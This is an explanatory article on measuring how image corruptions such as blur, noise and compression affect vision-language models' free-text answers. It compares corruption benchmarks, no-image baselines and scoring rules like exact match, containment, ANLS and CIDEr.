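# Scoring free-text answers from multimodal models on corrupted images

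## What corruption tests compare, and what can be counted

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that works with more than one kind of data. The models covered here take in an image and some text, usually a question about the image, and write text back. Researchers also call them vision-language models, and the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are examples. Most tests use sharp, well-lit pictures, but users also send photos blurred by a shaking phone, compressed by a messaging app, or taken on a foggy street.

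A corruption test measures how much degrading an image affects a model's answers. The tester asks a question about a good image, degrades the image, asks the same question again and compares the results. This is simple when the model picks from a list of options. It is harder when the model replies in its own words, because the tester has to decide what counts as correct, whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, how to treat "I can't tell", and how to combine the results into one robustness score.

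### Corruptions and severity levels

Corruption tests come from image classification, where a model picks one label from a fixed list instead of writing an answer. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which consists of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, altered by 15 programs that imitate everyday damage. Three programs add noise that imitates the grain of a low-light photograph, the randomness of light arriving in discrete units, or the coloured specks that bit errors can leave. Four imitate the blur from a badly focused lens, frosted glass, a moving camera or a rapid zoom. Four weather programs add snow, frost or fog, or change the brightness. Four digital programs change the contrast, stretch small regions elastically, pixelate the image or apply JPEG compression. Each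 program runs at five severity levels, which makes 75 corruptions in all.

A corruption in this sense is damage that nobody aimed at the model. An attacker can also study one particular model and search for the smallest change to the pixels that fools it, and such adversarial images measure the model's worst case. Corruption tests measure the average case. If f is the model, x an image, y its correct label and c a corruption from the set C, then

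corruption robustness = E over c in C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

which is the chance of a correct label on a corrupted image, averaged over the corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a second measure for very slight changes ε to the image: P( f(ε(x)) = f(x) ), the chance that the model gives the changed image the same label as the original. The correct label y does not appear in it at all. So a tester can compare an answer with the truth or with the model's own earlier answer, and either way the comparison comes down to an equals sign. ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 fixed labels, so a computer can check that sign without any argument. With free text, a person or a program has to judge it.

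Four later benchmarks carry the design over to multimodal models, and they come up repeatedly in what follows.

*Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MMCBench. In its image-to-text part, 29 corruptions are applied to images at a light and a heavy setting, and the model describes each corrupted image in detail. There are no reference answers (answers treated as correct). The score is the similarity between the new description and either the clean image or the model's description of the clean image.

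*R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 2,970 pairs of clean and corrupted images, with 33 corruptions at three strengths. The team applied some of the corruptions with software. For others, they changed the real conditions, such as by altering the lighting or placing an obstacle in front of the lens, and photographed the scene again.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests 11 openly downloadable models in 133 corrupted settings, made up of 42 corruptions at low, mid and high severity and seven changes that are either applied or not, such as a vertical flip. Its multiple-choice questions come from two existing tests, MMBench, which emphasizes visual perception, and MMMU-Pro, which emphasizes reasoning.

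Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on 80,655 image-question pairs, made by applying 19 corruptions at five severities to the images for 849 multiple-choice questions. The set, called Bench-C, includes only questions on which corruption made the answers of three small models waver, so its failure rates apply to fragile questions, not typical ones.

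*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) still uses the graded design, applying blur, JPEG compression, occlusion and noise at five levels each. But a severity number means little outside its own benchmark. Li and colleagues set their three strengths by human perception. At the low strength, a person can just notice the damage. At the middle one, the damage is obvious but does not interfere with understanding, and at the high one it is bad enough to mislead a person, for instance about how many people are in the scene. Saxena and colleagues ordered their levels by how damaged the image looks, but this was a poor guide to how much accuracy the models lost. On MMBench, darkening the image at high severity lowered the accuracy of nine models by 1.6 percentage points on average, while frosted-glass blur at low severity lowered it by 8.1. In some cases, the blur reduced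 accuracy more at low severity than at higher ones.

Human-defined corruption levels don't always match how well people perform. Five volunteers answered the R-Bench questions, and their average scores at low, mid and high strength were 0.671, 0.670 and 0.672 out of 1. The high level is supposed to mislead people, so a lower score would be expected there, although the team had screened out anyone who could not make sense of distorted images.

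The reference answer normally comes from the clean image. If the corruption has removed the detail that the question is about, a tester who marks the model wrong is judging it against something nobody could have seen in the corrupted image.

### Three answer formats

R-Bench uses all three answer formats that testers ask for and gives an example failure for each. In the multiple-choice example, a model asked how many signs an image contains chooses "3 signs" for the clean image and "2 signs" for the corrupted one. In the short-answer example, which offers no options, a model asked to identify the green logo on a car answers Monster Energy for the clean image and something like "Moller" for the corrupted one. In the captioning example, the model has to describe the whole image. It correctly mentions fluorescent lights on the ceiling of the clean image, but after corruption it describes a green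 exit sign hanging there instead. The expected short answers are under ten words long, and the captions are about forty.

Li and colleagues found that scores on corrupted images fell from multiple choice to short answers to captions. GPT-4o, the best model in their test, scored 0.735, 0.712 and 0.414 respectively. They concluded that corruption leads to errors more easily when the output is more complex, but their human volunteers' results make that doubtful. The volunteers scored 0.909, 0.678 and 0.425 on the same formats, with a steeper first drop, even though corruption barely affected their scores. Much of the drop probably comes from the formats and how the graders marked them. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, while a caption gets a fraction of a point for each detail that matches the reference.

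Of the four benchmarks, only R-Bench includes short free-text answers. VLM-RobustBench and Bench-C are entirely multiple choice, and MMCBench has only captions. These benchmarks therefore offer little evidence on how to score short free-text answers, so some of the evidence has to come from smaller studies.

### Why free text is hard to mark

One of those smaller studies, *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025), shows both of the main difficulties. It put open questions to GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus about images with noise, blur or JPEG compression at five severities. One question asks what kind of food a photograph shows. "Japanese food" is correct, and so is an answer that identifies the food as a replica, known in Japanese as *shokuhin sampuru*. These answers share almost no words, and many other phrasings would also be correct.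 The team read more than 3,700 answers by hand, and gives this as the main reason for using so few images: 36 easy questions, 29 tricky ones and 13 counting tasks.

Fixed reference answers avoid that labour but introduce a bias. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) points out that in the older open-ended benchmarks, a small variation in wording can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, which favours models that write in the benchmark's style. This can cause further errors on corrupted images, because a model may phrase its answer differently when the picture is poor ("it appears to be a bus" for "bus"). A strict grader would then record a loss of accuracy even though the model only added a hedge.

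The other difficulty, which is more particular to corruption, is vagueness. Borszukovszki and colleagues asked Claude where a photograph was taken. Given the clean image, Claude correctly named the Togetsukyo Bridge. As the blur increased, its answer became "Kyoto, Japan", and under heavy blur it became Lake Como in Italy. Lake Como is wrong. "Kyoto, Japan" is true, since the bridge is there, but it is less specific than the answer for the clean image. Whether it counts as correct depends on how much detail the question requires, and "Where was this photo taken?" does not specify that.

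The same problem arises with biological names, as when a model answers "conifer" and the label is "Norway spruce". *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) places both terms on a tree of categories and scores two things separately: how much of the answer's path down the tree is correct, and how much of the full path to the label the answer covers. For a picture of a train, "a mode of transport" scores 1.00 on the first and 0.75 on the second. A single right-or-wrong mark can't show both that the answer is true and that it omits a quarter of the path.

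When a multiple-choice question has only one correct option, two correct answers must be the same. Free-text answers can be vague, so a model can be right both times with different answers, such as naming the bridge first and then the city. If it is wrong both times, someone has to decide whether "Lake Como" and "a lake in northern Italy" are the same mistake.

### Four outcomes for each question

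Once a grader has marked the model's answers for the clean and corrupted images, each question falls into one of four groups. The model was right on both images, right only on the clean one, right only on the corrupted one, or wrong on both. Li and colleagues illustrate the second group with a question about the weather. The reference answer is "clear", and the model answers "sunny" for the clean image and "rainy" for the corrupted one.

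For Bench-C, Sui and colleagues counted all four outcomes across the 13 models they tested. The models answered correctly on both images in 39.91% of the clean-corrupted pairs, only on the clean image in 12.04%, only on the corrupted image in 4.82%, and on neither in 43.23%. Accuracy fell by only about seven points because the answers that went from wrong to right offset some of those that went from right to wrong.

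Models sometimes answer a question wrongly on the clean image and correctly on the corrupted one. Luck explains some of these recoveries, since on a yes-or-no question such as "Is the bench brown?", from the set that Borszukovszki and colleagues used, any change to a wrong answer makes it right. Luck may not be the only cause. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report that performance on a whole task, and even on a single question, can improve when the image gets worse. Sui and colleagues found that gains on originally wrong questions grew with severity, but so did the damage to originally right ones, which was larger. They interpret the pattern as instability. Under either interpretation, a score has to account for the recoveries.

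Questions that the model gets wrong on both the clean and the corrupted image need to be split further, by whether the wrong answer stayed the same or changed. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects disappeared. On one benchmark, RePOPE, about half of the answers never changed. Most of those were correct, but they also saw models keep familiar answers that were wrong. One image in the paper shows an ostrich edited to have three legs. A model that answers "two" because ostriches have two legs will probably give the same answer when the image is blurred.

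### An example with two invented models

The rest of the discussion uses counts from two imaginary models, A and B. Each answers the same 100 free-text questions, first on clean images and then on the same images with one corruption at one severity. A real benchmark produces a table of these counts for every corruption at every severity, which makes 95 tables per model in Bench-C. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither model ever refuses to answer, and when a model answers a question correctly on both the clean and the corrupted image, its two answers mean the same thing.

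| Number of questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean, right on corrupted | 70 | 45 |
| Right on clean, wrong on corrupted | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong on clean, right on corrupted | 2 | 9 |
| Wrong on both | 8 | 31 |
| *of which the same wrong answer twice* | 3 | 30 |
| Total right on clean images | 90 | 60 |
| Total right on corrupted images | 72 | 54 |
| Right with the image removed | 40 | 45 |

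The last row comes from a separate run in which the tester asks each question without an image, as Saxena and colleagues did. Correct answers in this run come from the wording of the question, general knowledge or guessing.

Whether model A or model B is more robust depends on the comparison. Model A is well ahead on the corrupted images, but it was further ahead on the clean ones and loses more correct answers to corruption. Model B loses fewer, but it had fewer to begin with, and on nearly a third of the questions it gives the same wrong answer to the clean and corrupted versions. Model B also scores higher than model A when no image is shown, and its score on the corrupted images is not far above its score without images.

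## Choosing questions that depend on seeing the image

Useful questions require the image and can still be answered after it is corrupted. A model that can answer a question without the image will look robust to blur even if it handles blur badly. If the blur has removed the detail the question is about, a wrong answer doesn't show a weakness in the model. To find useful questions, testers can run the models without the image, show the corrupted images to people, or keep the questions on which corruption changes some models' answers.

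### Running the model without the image

Saxena and colleagues subtract the no-image baseline, which is a model's accuracy with the image removed, from its clean accuracy to get the visual gain:

visual gain = clean accuracy − no-image baseline

For the two invented models, the gain is 90 − 40 = 50 points for model A and 60 − 45 = 15 points for model B. If a corruption destroyed the image completely, model A would lose about 50 points and model B only about 15, so model B's score can't fall much on these questions, however badly the images are corrupted.

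Real benchmarks differ by about this much. Across the nine models in the main comparison of Saxena and colleagues, the visual gain was 43.6 to 50.8 points on MMBench (46.7 on average) and 7.1 to 17.0 on MMMU-Pro (11.9 on average). Qwen3-VL-4B had the smallest gain on MMMU-Pro, scoring 31.5% with the images and 24.4% without them. The most harmful of the 133 corrupted settings lowered its score there by 7.4 points, compared with 26.3 on MMBench. The MMMU-Pro drop alone would make the model look more robust than it is. The model scored higher on corrupted MMMU-Pro images than on clean ones in about three-quarters of the settings. The average improvement was half a point, or fewer than three of the 532 questions, so the corruptions were probably just reshuffling its guesses. Dividing each drop by the visual gain, as the team also does, rescales the drops but can't add information that the questions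 didn't provide.

Visual gain can also be small because the model can't answer the questions even with the image. On clean MMMU-Pro images, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons at length before answering scored 50.0%, while the version that answers directly scored 35.2%. Their worst drops were 23.1 and 9.0 points, respectively. Since both versions answered the same questions, some of those questions must need the image, but the direct version was too weak to show it. Visual gain therefore depends on both the model and the questions, and a tester has to look at the questions one by one to decide which to keep.

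*MMGist* (2026) tests whether questions depend on the image by sampling eight answers to each from models that see only the text. Text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the benchmark that MMMU-Pro is based on. The paper attributes this to wording that leaves only one plausible answer and to questions that test general knowledge. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, adds shortcuts specific to multiple choice, such as eliminating options or working back from the form of the numbers offered. Asking for free-text answers removes those shortcuts, but some questions can still be answered without the image. *ASTERISM* (2026) gives the example of a question about code that prints nothing because 200 is not greater than 333, which the reader can work out from the question alone.

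Without the image, a model is much less likely to guess a free-text answer correctly than a yes/no or multiple-choice one, so a correct free-text answer is much better evidence that the question can be answered from its text alone. For *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), five models answered 4,751 questions with and without the image. At least one model was right without the image on 46.1% of them, and one existing rule would mark all of those as answerable from text. The share was 86.2% for yes/no questions, 61.0% for multiple choice and 17.5% for the other open questions. If all five models had guessed at random, it would have been 96.9% for yes/no questions (1 − (1/2)⁵) and 69.9% for multiple choice. The real models fell below these figures partly because GPT-5.5 returned nothing in 79% of its runs without the image.

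Asking a closed question several times, as in *MMGist*, reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but a model that always picks option B will still guess correctly whenever B is the answer.

It is possible to write questions that pass this check. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered the tested models' scores by 34 to 61 points even on the easiest phrasing of each question, and the drop was large for every question type. The benchmark's questions were generated from the images.

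### How much of the image a question needs

A large visual gain shows that the image matters, but the model may need only a small part of it. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing without Looking* using POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a named object is in the picture. A vision-language model cuts an image into patches and passes each one to its language component as a token, a list of numbers. Removing a random 75% of these tokens lowered the scores of two models, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, by only about three points. Two larger models showed no steady decline and scored slightly higher than normal with a quarter of their tokens removed. The set has 300 questions, so three points is about nine answers.

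The result is less startling than it looks. By the time the team deleted the tokens, the model's vision component had already mixed information between patches, so each surviving token could carry traces of its deleted neighbours. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and also damaged the images directly, which they say gave qualitatively similar results. The numbers are rather different, though. These are the POPE accuracies of the four models, in percent:

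| Model | Clean | Half blacked out | Three-quarters blacked out | 75% noise mixed in | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 87 | 77 | 65 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 | 87 | 76 | 72 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 87 | 81 | 60 | 50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94 | 89 | 80 | 54 | 57 |

Blacking out three-quarters of the picture lowered the first two models' scores by 18 points each, six times as much as deleting three-quarters of the tokens. With no image, all seven models in the wider study fell to between 50% and 57% on POPE, where guessing gives 50%. They were also near chance on MME, another yes/no benchmark. On A-OKVQA, they scored between 38% and 51% without the image, well above the 25% expected from guessing among its usual four options.

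"No image" here means a plain black picture, because some of the models don't accept a question without an image. When the team ran POPE again with "unknown" as an extra option, six of the seven models answered "no" to practically every question about the black picture. They weren't guessing, since a black picture contains no baseball glove. Their answers explain the 50%, because "no" is the reference answer for half of the questions.

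Other testers remove the image differently. *ASTERISM* replaces it with a grey picture, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) omits it and leaves the prompt unchanged, and *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tells the model that no image is available and to use only the text. The last approach encourages guessing, so it probably gives the highest baseline and the strictest check on whether the text is enough. With an unchanged prompt, a model may return empty replies, as GPT-5.5 did.

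Lan and colleagues offer three explanations for why accuracy holds up when so much of the image is gone. The image may repeat the same information, the questions may need only a rough impression of the scene, or the model may be relying on regularities in language, such as which objects people usually mention together.

Redundancy probably explains much of the token result, because blacked-out images hurt performance much more. The question itself can also introduce redundancy. One item in *ASTERISM* has two weather screenshots, and either is enough to reach the answer "Suitable". Corrupting only one screenshot would have no effect, even though the question depends on seeing an image.

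The models answer "no" on POPE when the picture is black, so language habits can't explain their correct "yes" answers. But the habit of answering "no" does help hide the damage. In the run with the "unknown" option, blacking out three-quarters of the image lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 92% to 61% on the "yes" questions, but only from 96% to 95% on the "no" questions. The overall score averages the two, so it shows only about half the loss on the "yes" questions. On a test of this kind, a tester learns almost nothing from questions about objects that aren't there.

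The evidence for the rough-impression reading comes from edited images. The team replaced an object with a different one in 117 images and asked whether the original object was present. The correct answer was always "no", but the six reported models said "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. Something in the rest of the scene must have prompted those answers, because a black picture doesn't have that effect. This is partly a language habit too, since the model sees a baseball field and answers that there is a glove. Blacking out only the object's pixels gives weaker evidence. Most models kept saying "yes", but a black patch in the shape of a glove still looks like a glove, and the models said "yes" less often when a black rectangle covered the outline as well.

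Free-text descriptions have no such floor. The team measured how much of an image's annotated content the models' descriptions covered on AMBER, a benchmark in which models describe pictures in their own words. Coverage was 38–65% for clean images, 27–43% with three-quarters of the image blacked out, and at most 13% with no image. The team calls the changes under partial damage limited, and the models did lose much less than three-quarters of their coverage, but they still lost between a fifth and about a third of it.

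### Checking that a person could still answer

The no-image baseline identifies questions that are too easy to answer without the image, but not questions that corruption has made impossible to answer. The obvious way to find the latter is to ask people to answer them using the corrupted images.

When Li and colleagues took questions from existing datasets for R-Bench, they kept the old answers only if their human experts could answer correctly, and rewrote the rest. That makes the reference answers fair for the clean images, but not necessarily for the corrupted ones. A third of the questions use images with high-severity damage, which R-Bench defines as damage that misleads people, so a person may well get those questions wrong.

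The team then tested five volunteers, who first looked at examples of all 33 corruptions and then answered questions in random order, with the three formats mixed together. The team dropped the best and worst performers in case someone with photographic experience was unusually good at reading damaged images, so the human baseline is the mean of the other three. GPT-4o scored below this baseline on multiple choice but above it on short answers, where people scored 0.678.

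Li and colleagues attribute the low human score on short answers to open-ended questions, which people answered in different ways, and not to corruption. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with their reason for not scoring the volunteers on clean images, which was that people's answers there almost match the reference. If people phrase things differently from the reference, they should do so on clean images too. Without a clean score for the volunteers, we can't tell how much of the missing 0.322 comes from unreadable images and how much from the grading. A human baseline for free text needs scores on both clean and corrupted images, marked by the same grader.

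Even so, the human scores change which corruptions look like the model's weak points. R-Bench groups its corruptions by the stage at which the damage happens. GPT-4o scored lowest, 0.572, on damage at the camera, such as a shaking or obstructed lens. The volunteers also did worst there, and their score of 0.602 was only 0.030 higher, which suggests that camera damage makes the questions hard for everybody. The widest gap, 0.088, was for faulty decoding at the receiving end, which mostly shifts colours and brightness. GPT-4o scored 0.620 on those images and people scored 0.708.

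Averages like these can't show whether a particular question is still fair. To check, a tester can give the corrupted image to several people who haven't seen the clean one, and drop the question at that severity if they can't answer it. This is expensive, which may be why large benchmarks rarely do it.

A cheaper alternative is to set severity by what models can still do. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the damage:

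retained ability = (degraded accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

Chance is 0.5 for questions with two options and 0 for free-form answers. Using a separate set of calibration questions, the paper picks three levels at which the median model keeps as close as possible to 75%, 50% and 25% of its ability. On a task with blurred stripes, the median model kept 87% of its ability at a blur of 0.37 (relative to the width of the stripe pattern), 48% at 0.40 and 2% at 0.43. Three levels chosen by eye could easily all fall on one side of that drop. However, a level defined by model failure doesn't show whether a person could still answer. The median also obscures large differences between models. On the most faded colour images, one model kept 38% of its ability and another 7%.

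### Keeping the questions whose answers change

Sui and colleagues took a third route for Bench-C and let the corruptions pick the questions. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and ran three small models on them, none of which is among the 13 they later tested. For each model and each type of corruption, they recorded the answers at the five severity levels and measured how much those answers varied, using a normalised form of Gini impurity, a standard measure of how mixed a group is:

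G = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pₖ²)

Here K is the number of options and pₖ is the share of the five answers that went to option k. Suppose a question has four options and a model answers A, A, A, B, C as the blur gets worse. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, their squares add up to 0.44, and G = 4/3 × 0.56 ≈ 0.75. If the model answers A all five times, G is 0.

The team averaged G over the 19 corruptions and the three models to get one score per question. They also required each model's average to be above zero, so that a question couldn't qualify because of one very unstable model. That left 1,750 questions. They then added a novelty score, which is higher for questions whose image and text differ from those already chosen, and kept the 849 questions whose combined score was above the mean.

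The formula contains no reference answer, so it measures instability rather than correctness. It also leaves out the clean image. If a model is right on the clean image and then gives the same wrong answer at all five severities, G for that corruption is 0, even though this is a clear failure. Such a question may still score well on the other 18 corruptions, but the formula gives higher scores when answers change between severities than when the model is consistently wrong. Answers can also change because a small model never knew the answer and any disturbance moves it from one guess to another.

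To see whether the choice of models mattered, the team left out each one in turn and repeated the selection. With the pool of 1,750 held fixed, between 705 and 727 of the 849 questions were selected again. When they also recalculated the pool, between 641 and 690 were. So a different trio of models would have produced a broadly similar set, but up to a quarter of the questions depended on including one particular model. The filter also made questions about maps, charts and web pages more common, and questions about driving and coarse perception rarer.

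This approach handles the no-image problem with almost no extra work, since a model that answers from the text alone gives the same answer at every severity and the question drops out. But it also drops questions that models can still answer because enough of the image survives the corruption. The selection depends on the outcome that the test is meant to measure, so Bench-C's failure rates apply only to fragile questions. The approach is better suited to comparing how models fail. Screening with the no-image baseline avoids this bias because the tester chooses questions without looking at the corrupted results. Failure rates on the remaining questions then measure how often corruption breaks answers that need the image.

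The Gini score needs adjusting for free text, which has no fixed number of options K. With five answers, 1 − Σ pₖ² is at most 0.8, when all five differ, so multiplying by 5/4 rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Before computing the shares pₖ, the tester has to decide which answers count as the same, or the filter will select questions on which the model only changed its wording.

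## Scoring free text by exact match and other fixed rules

The cheapest way to decide whether an answer is correct is to use a fixed rule, a short program that compares the model's text with a reference answer and always gives the same text the same score. The common rules compare characters and words, not meanings, so they can penalise the hedged and vaguer answers that image corruption causes.

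In an invented example, a photograph shows a shop and the question is "What does the sign say?" The reference answer is "Hilltop Bakery". Of ten people who also answered the question, seven wrote "Hilltop Bakery", two wrote "bakery" and one wrote "Hilltop". A model answers for the clean image and at three severities of blur, and four rules score each answer as follows.

| Image | Model's answer | Exact match | VQA accuracy | Containment | ANLS |
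|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Hilltop Bakery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Light blur | The image is a little blurry, but the sign appears to say Hilltop Bakery | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium blur | Bakery | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy blur | Hilltop Battery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

A person would accept the answer under light blur, hesitate over "Bakery" and reject "Hilltop Battery". Exact match rejects all three. Of the three, ANLS gives credit only to "Hilltop Battery", which is wrong.

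### Exact match and VQA accuracy

Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals a reference answer after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. Normalisation usually lowercases both texts, deletes punctuation and articles, and writes numbers in one form, so that "Two." matches "2". It does not match synonyms, such as "tan" for "brown", an example from the visual reasoning benchmark *MagiC* (2025). It also leaves in remarks about picture quality, so the light-blur answer scores 0.

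VQA accuracy, named after visual question answering, allows for people giving different answers to the same question. Ten people answer each question, and the model's score depends on how many of them gave its answer:

VQA accuracy = min(number of matching human answers / 3, 1)

Two people wrote "bakery", so that answer scores 2/3. The official code averages the score over the ten ways of leaving one person out, which lowers it to 0.6 for two matches and 0.9 for three. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to vision-language models, the VQAv2 benchmark uses this rule, and OK-VQA and VizWiz use similar ones.

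When blur makes a model's answer less specific, VQA accuracy sometimes still gives it some credit, but only if some of the ten human annotators gave the same vague answer. It doesn't help with hedged answers such as "it appears to be a bus", because people typing a short answer about a clear photograph don't write that way.

### Containment

Containment gives 1 if the normalised reference appears anywhere in the normalised answer. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) says that evaluators now use it more often than exact match, because current models tend to add extra words to a correct answer. Containment handles the hedge in the table and agrees with a strict human marker on all four answers there.

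Containment makes the opposite error and accepts answers it shouldn't. If the model answers the heavily blurred image with "Hilltop Bakery, Hilltop Battery or Hillside Brewery", the answer contains the reference and scores 1. A model that can't decide between three equally likely candidates would be right a third of the time if it had to pick one, but containment marks it right every time it lists all three. So a model that lists more possibilities as the image gets worse can lose much of its ability to see without losing any points. Denials cause the same problem, because "I can't see a bus" contains "bus".

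Counting an answer as correct whenever it contains the reference is especially likely to inflate the scores of models that reason at length before answering. *MemLens* (2026), a test of models' long-term memory, warns that this occurs when the reasoning happens to mention the reference. Scoring only the final answer can limit the problem. Short references can also match by accident, since "no" is part of "know" and "4" is part of "14". Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, count a match only if it falls on whole words and the reference has more than three characters. This avoids these accidental matches but also excludes answers such as "red" and "4".

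### Edit distance for text in images

When a question asks the model to read text, a small slip may deserve partial credit. ANLS, short for average normalised Levenshtein similarity, gives it. The Levenshtein or edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The rule divides this by the length of the longer string:

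NL = edit distance / length of the longer string

score = 1 − NL if NL < 0.5, otherwise 0

If a question has several reference answers, the best score counts, and ANLS is the average over all questions. If the reference is "hilltop bakery" and the model answers "hilltop battery", the two differ by two edits and the longer string has 15 characters, so NL is 0.13 and the score is 0.87. The answer "bakery" is missing eight of the reference's 14 characters, so NL is 0.57 and the score is 0.

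ANLS's partial credit suits an OCR engine that misreads a letter better than a language model, which tends to turn half-read letters into a different real word. The problem is worse with numbers. If blur makes the model read 2019 as 2014, one character in four is wrong and the answer scores 0.75, although anyone who needed the year would call it an error. ANLS can thus understate the damage from blur, and it can also give 0 to a correct answer in a long sentence.

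ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, accepts any number within 5% of the reference. For a year, this tolerance would accept an answer that is off by about a century.

### Caption metrics

Captions are too long for any of these rules. The usual alternative is CIDEr, which measures how many short runs of words a caption shares with captions that people wrote for the same image. It counts runs of one to four words and gives more weight to runs that are rare across the whole dataset, so sharing "double-decker" counts for much more than sharing "on a". The version in the standard scoring code also penalises differences in length:

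CIDEr = 10 × average of [ similarity × exp(−(difference in words)² / 72) ]

The similarity is the cosine between the two captions' weighted counts, where 1 means identical, averaged over the four run lengths and all the human captions. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so scores above 100 are common and the numbers are not percentages.

Suppose a caption is identical to its only human reference and scores 10. Under blur, the model writes the same caption but begins with "The image is quite blurry, but it shows". The eight extra words multiply the score by exp(−64/72), or 0.41, and also reduce the similarity, so the new caption scores below 4.1 even though it describes the scene just as well.

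For R-Bench, Li and colleagues rejected CIDEr and two other caption metrics, BLEU and SPICE. BLEU measures what share of the caption's word runs appear in the references, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that the captions mention. Li and colleagues argue that all three tend to penalise errors instead of rewarding correct content, so better models that write more complete answers can get lower scores. They expect the problem to be worst when the tester compares a model's answers on clean and corrupted images. This fits how the metrics work, since all three lower a caption's score for a true detail that no reference mentions. The argument applies less to models trained to write one short sentence.

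### How often the rules disagree with people

Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VISTAQA*, a benchmark with free-text answers, compared exact match with human marks on 250 responses. They chose the sample so that roughly half of the responses were correct. Exact match agreed with the people on 52.0% of them, which might suggest that it works about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce, shows otherwise:

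κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two markers would agree if each kept its overall share of "right" marks but gave them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the same sample, GPT-5.4 acting as a model judge agreed with the human markers on 93.2% of responses. With chance agreement at about 50%, its kappa is (0.932 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.864. A smaller judge, Qwen2.5-14B, had a kappa of 0.840, and exact match had a kappa of 0.00.

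Exact match also had an F1 score of 0, which means that it never accepted a response that people accepted. The three numbers are consistent only if exact match rejected all 250 responses, so the 52.0% is the share that people rejected too. In a corruption test, a rule that behaved like this would give the model 0% on both clean and corrupted images, so corruption would appear to have no effect.

Exact match works much better when models keep their answers short. Ye and colleagues told six models to answer "using a single word or phrase" and scored them on six benchmarks with each benchmark's own rule. A language model then reviewed more than 36,000 answers that the rules had marked wrong, comparing each with the reference answers. People who checked 570 of its decisions found that 97.6% of the answers it accepted were acceptable.

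On ST-VQA and TextVQA, which both ask about text in photographs, 28–48% and 21–32% of the answers marked wrong were acceptable. On the half of ChartQA with machine-written questions, at most 4% were. In one case from the paper, a model said that a jet belonged to "Air France" and was marked wrong because the reference answer was "Airfrance".

The type of answer explains much of the variation. Among answers that the rules rejected, the judge accepted 36.4% of those that read out text from the image and 39.2% of those that combined several items. The rate was lowest for numbers, dates and yes/no answers, which make up 86.4% of the answers to the machine-written ChartQA questions. On DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, the partial credit given by ANLS helps with small differences. The judge accepted 19–46% of the answers counted as errors there, but correcting them raised the models'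 scores by only 1.4 to 2.9 points, compared with 7.5 to 10.8 on ST-VQA.

### Wording changes that look like damage

A rule that rejects some correct answers can still give a fair comparison between clean and corrupted images if it rejects them at the same rate on both. Model A from the earlier example is right on 90 clean images and 72 corrupted ones, a true drop of 18 points. Suppose exact match recognises 80% of its correct answers on both. The scores become 72 and 57.6, and the drop shrinks to 14.4 points, which is still a fifth of the clean score. Now suppose exact match recognises 90% of the correct clean answers but only 75% of the correct corrupted ones, because the model hedges more on corrupted images. The scores become 81 and 54, and the drop grows to 27 points, a third of which is due to the change in wording.

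The rate is likely to change. Borszukovszki and colleagues found that models sometimes mistook images with heavy noise for pointillist paintings, which are made of small coloured dots, and didn't always keep to the requested answer format. A response can also admit to a problem with the image and still state a specific answer, and string rules can't distinguish the two. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), which blurs parts of scientific figures, marks them separately.

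The size of the effect is harder to establish. Ye and colleagues kept the images the same and found that harmless rewordings of the instruction changed whether the official rule marked an answer correct on 6–23% of questions. Some of those changes presumably reflect different answers, not just different phrasing.

Measured drops are often small, so even a small change in wording could matter. Xing and colleagues report that the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 58.2 on TextVQA with the original images. Adding noise, blur, snow or fog lowered the score by 1.1 to 4.9 points, and snow lowered it the most. If snow had only made the model's answers wordier, so that the scoring rule rejected a tenth of the answers it had accepted before, the score would have fallen by 5.8 points, more than the measured drop. This probably didn't happen, because LLaVA-1.5's training included instructions to answer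 in a single word or phrase, but the score alone can't rule it out.

### Fixed rules in recent corruption studies

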